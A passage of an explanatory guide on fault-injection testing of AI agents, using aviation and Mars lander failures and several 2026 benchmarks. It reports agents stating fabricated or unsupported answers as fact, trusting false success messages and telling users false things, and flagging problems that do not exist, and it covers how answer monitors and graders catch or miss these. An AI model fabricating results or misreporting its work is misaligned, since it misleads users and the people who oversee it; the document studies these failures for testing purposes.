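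The crew on the flight before Flight 610 had the same faulty sensor and the same repeated nose-down commands, but they used a manual fallback, switching off the electric stabiliser trim, and landed safely in Jakarta. Their report did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the trim, and the aircraft took off again the next morning with the fault still there. An agent that uses a fallback should therefore record the unresolved disagreement where the next run will find it. Otherwise, the agent may restart with the same belief and no record that it had been doubted.

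The agent can also ask a person. It should send both readings, when it took each one, and the action it has paused, because a person who receives only the agent's conclusion can't see that the evidence conflicts. People need time to understand an unfamiliar problem. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. They were dealing with several other warnings, and the first officer at first couldn't find the checklist the captain had asked for. After the accidents, the FAA required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

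A lander can't pause its descent or wait for instructions from Earth. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's points out that Mars Polar Lander's descent lasted 5.5 minutes and that the lander couldn't pause during it. It would have kept falling or burning fuel while it waited. A radio signal takes at least three minutes each way between Mars and Earth, so even the fastest reply would have arrived after the landing. An aircraft also has to keep moving to stay in the air, and leaving a badly set stabiliser where it is can be as dangerous as moving it.

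Designers of these machines therefore have to decide in advance how to respond to a disagreement, by comparing the harm each possible mistake would cause. For Mars Polar Lander, stopping the engines at 40 metres was certain to destroy the lander, while stopping them slightly late after touchdown risked tipping it over. The software could have discarded every touchdown signal from before the lander reached 40 metres and for two seconds afterwards, when the lander could not yet have been on the ground. This would have prevented the first mistake without making the second more likely.

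## Testing whether an agent's checks work

Before Mars Polar Lander's descent, JPL's team had correctly listed engine shutdown from a false touchdown signal as a possible failure, but relied on a description of the software and its tests. A more direct method is to send the software a false touchdown signal and see whether the engines stop. This method, called *fault injection*, also works for AI agents.

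### Setting up the test

The tester first runs the agent on the unaltered task, because an agent that can't do the task will fail even if its checks work. The log should record every read, write and reply in order. The tester then repeats the task with one fault added and everything else unchanged. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that records every tool reply in a clean run, then replays those replies with one altered. If the agent then makes calls it didn't make in the clean run, those calls go to the real tools.

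The tester has to run each fault test several times, since agents vary from run to run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63 percent of the time. The tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred. Two of the faults in Kraishan's study took effect in only 71 and 74 percent of runs, because the agent didn't always call the affected tool.

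| What the tester does | What a sound agent does | What failure looks like in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a fact after the agent has read it | Reads it again before the write and uses the new value | The write contains the old value |
| Withholds part or all of an observation | Treats the missing part as unknown, then tries another source or reports the gap | A definite answer that the incomplete reply can't support |
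| Suppresses a write but returns "success" | Reads the record back and finds it unchanged | The agent reports success before reading the record, or despite reading it |
| Changes a rule that has held many times | Notices that the old action no longer works and tests alternatives | Repeats of the old action, or later steps that assume it worked |

### A fact that changes after the agent reads it

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on booking clinic appointments. After an agent had read a session's location, the test program moved the session. The agent could still open the original page, which showed the new location, but Claude Opus 5 completed none of the 16 tasks. With a reminder to check and a link to the page, it completed 2 and followed the link only once. When the confirmation step showed the current location, it completed 15.

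In a second test, the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 reread the policy every time and got all 10 claims right. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got none. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to look again. Passing one task therefore doesn't show that a model checks its beliefs in general.

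*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes in 227 tasks. Some tasks become impossible partway through, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 35.4 percent. Recurring errors included acting on outdated information and failing to verify the result after changing the plan. Newer models such as Opus 5 may do better.

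### Missing data and false success

Tests that use only error messages make agents look safer than they are. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) ran four models through 2,100 tests with tool faults. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15 percent of runs. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, they did so in 38 percent. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

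In a separate experiment, only the reply varied and the rest of the fault stayed the same. Agents gave false answers in 35 percent of runs when the reply contained partial data, 20 percent when it was empty and 16 percent when it was an explicit refusal. A tester should therefore use all three types of reply.

A false success message is harder to detect because nothing appears to be missing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suppressed changes to airline reservations while the tool still reported success. Agents relied on the false message in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs, they never saw evidence that the reservation was unchanged. In 27, they saw it only after relying on the message. In the other 17, they had already seen it, so earlier or more frequent checks would not have helped in those runs.

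The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message only once. GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the message in all 25 of its runs, and in 20 of them it saw the unchanged reservation only afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 did not see the unchanged reservation at all in 20 of its 27 runs.

In 26 of the 27 late cases, the agent had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end of the run. A tester who read only the final message might count these as successes, even though the agent had already told the user something false or acted on it.

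### Evidence against a strong expectation

To test how an agent handles a strong expectation, the tester must first let the agent form one. In *EvoBelief* (2026), a blue key opens a locked door for 20 episodes. From the 21st episode only a green key works, and the agent isn't told about the change. An agent may reasonably try the blue key first, but it should notice that the door is still locked and try another key.

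The tester should reverse some rules as well as replace others with new ones. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changed which factors affected an outcome and reversed the direction of one factor's effect. Agents found the new factors but missed the reversal in 17.7 percent of episodes, and found the reversal but missed the new factors in 4.1 percent. Agents may have held on to the old rule, but a reversal is also harder to identify because the agent has to work out the direction both before and after the change.

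*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) scores an agent's log after an action that had no effect. The agent gets 2 points if it acknowledges the failure in its reasoning and adapts, 1 if it responds sensibly without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it continues as if the action had worked.

Testers can make examples of robot failures without staging accidents by altering recordings of successful movements. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) replaced the final picture in such recordings with the first, so that nothing appeared to have happened. They used these and other altered examples to train a failure detector, which correctly judged 77 percent of the movements in a new set from a real robot arm. That figure doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms.

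### Measuring the checks

Five measures give a fuller picture:

- **Wrong beliefs caught** is the share of actions based on a false belief that the check stops in time.
- **Sound actions blocked** is the share of correct actions that the check stops, also called the false-alarm rate.
- **Writes without the required evidence** counts every write for which the log contains no recent enough reading of a listed precondition, even if the write turned out well.
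- **Added time and cost** compares the same tasks with and without the check.
- **Task success** is the share of tasks completed correctly.

A test should measure both how many bad commands a check catches and how many good ones it lets through, because a robot that refuses every command would catch every bad one. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) therefore reports both. Its check reduced the share of invalid instructions that a robot acted on from 92.7 to 2.8 percent, while letting through 94 percent of normal commands. For a similar reason, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) penalises an agent for announcing a change before it has happened.

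Suppose 5 percent of an agent's beliefs are wrong, and a check catches 90 percent of them and blocks 2 percent of sound actions. In 1,000 actions:

| | Check stops it | Check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is wrong (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Belief is right (950) | 19 | 931 |

Of the check's 64 alarms, 45 (70 percent) are justified. This share depends on how common wrong beliefs are. With the same check, 98 percent of alarms would be justified in a test where half the beliefs are wrong, but only about 18 percent would be justified in everyday use if 0.5 percent of beliefs were wrong. The tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs and recalculate the share of justified alarms for the conditions in which the agent will work.

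A low false-alarm rate can still cause trouble in long tasks. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 sound actions is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The check would needlessly interrupt about 64 percent of such runs, or about 95 percent at the 6 percent rate in the robot study. Keeping needless interruptions below 10 percent of runs would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, the tester would need to run the check on roughly 1,400 sound actions without a single false alarm.

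False alarms can be a serious problem. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that reviews an agent's final answer, and an early version rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The final version mostly used ordinary code to compare the answer with the tools' replies, and it let agents revise rejected answers. It raised correct results from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and reduced false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent, but supervising the agent's steps added an average of 6.4 model calls per run. On partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The monitor started supervising steps only after an error message, which partial data doesn't produce.

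Agents also report problems that don't exist. Kraishan found that they treated a result as a problem in 91 percent of runs with an explicit error and 59 percent with a plausible wrong value, but also in 27 percent of runs where the call had worked. The 59 percent alone would therefore overstate how well agents detect wrong values. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it.

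### Why task success hides lucky guesses

In a setting where the same agent's belief is right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds 95 percent of the time without the check. With the check, it completes 98 percent of the actions based on a true belief, so its success rate falls to $0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 93 percent, if nobody resumes the blocked ones. Judged by task success alone, the check looks harmful, although it reduces the share of actions taken on a false belief from 5 to 0.5 percent.

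An agent that never checks can still succeed by guessing that a fact hasn't changed. A tester can detect this by counting the writes an agent makes without the required evidence, because an agent that never checks fails this measure every time. The tester can also change the fact in half the runs, so that acting on the old value works only half the time.

Two agents with similar success rates can fail in different ways. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 gave correct results in 68 percent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63 percent. But DeepSeek-V4 stated a false answer in 5.5 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Haiku. In its other failures, DeepSeek-V4 reported the problem or gave no result.

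### Testing stated uncertainty

Innovation tests can miss some errors in a filter's estimate, such as the one caused by the cart's hidden sensor offset. In a simulation, or on a track where someone has measured the cart's true position $x$, the tester can compare the estimate with the truth:

$$\epsilon = \frac{(x - \hat{x})^2}{P}$$

Engineers call this the *normalised estimation error squared*. If the filter's variance $P$ is right, $\epsilon$ averages 1 over many runs. The tester takes one value from each run, because errors within a run are correlated. With 100 runs and one state variable, the average should fall between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95 percent of the time. A higher average means that $P$ is too small or the estimates are biased, and a lower one means that $P$ is too large.

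With its 10-centimetre offset and a stated standard deviation of about 4 centimetres, the cart would average about 7, a clear failure.

The tester uses a *calibration test* for an agent that states its confidence as a percentage. The test groups beliefs by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of beliefs in each group that were true. If an agent is 95 percent confident in each of 200 beliefs, about 190 should be true. If only 170 are, the agent is overconfident at that level.

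A tester should test both whether the agent's confidence is calibrated and whether its wrong beliefs tend to receive lower confidence than its right ones. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time and always states 95 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which beliefs to check.

High confidence takes a lot of evidence to verify. In the earlier example with a penalty of 200, the limit on the chance of error was 0.8 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the chance is below that limit, a tester would have to check about 370 independent beliefs at the same confidence level and find that all of them are true.

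### Giving the agent the true state

An agent may fail a task because it held a false belief or because it made a bad decision based on a true one. The tester can distinguish these causes by running the task again and giving the agent the true state, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of belief inertia. Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of its tasks normally and 85 percent when given the true state. Better beliefs could then raise its completion rate by up to about 25 percentage points, but the other 15 percent of tasks fail for some other reason, such as poor planning.

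Kadu and colleagues' experiments come close to making this comparison for a single fact. Showing Opus 5 the clinic's current location removed nearly all its failures, so it could make the right decision once it had the fact. Showing the current insurance policy raised Sonnet 5 from 1 to 9 correct claims out of 10, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 0 to 5, so Gemini needed more than the current value. The comparison isn't exact, because the display also drew attention to the fact and saved the agent a lookup.

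### Checking the test and deciding

The test itself can be wrong. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their test while developing it, 7 of which had already affected records containing a verdict on a model. Before testing an agent, they run simple scripts to confirm that the change happens at the right moment, that the task is still possible, and that the grader distinguishes good behaviour from bad. They also tested their grading system on 39 deliberately corrupted records designed by another AI system. It detected 25 and accepted 12 as clean, although they dispute some of the expected answers.

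Automatic graders are particularly weak at finding when an agent first relied on a false message. The best grader that He and colleagues tested identified the exact step in only 51 percent of cases. People should therefore read a sample of the logs, including runs that the grader passed.

The tester should set the acceptance limits before the first run. For irreversible writes, a sensible limit is no writes without the required evidence, but a short test can't show that the agent meets it. After 20 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be almost 14 percent. It takes about 300 runs without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

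A pass applies only to the model, instructions and tools in the test. When He and colleagues removed a cue in the prompt to read the reservation back, agents relied on the false success message in all 115 runs, up from 76. Even a small change to the prompt is therefore a reason to run the tests again.
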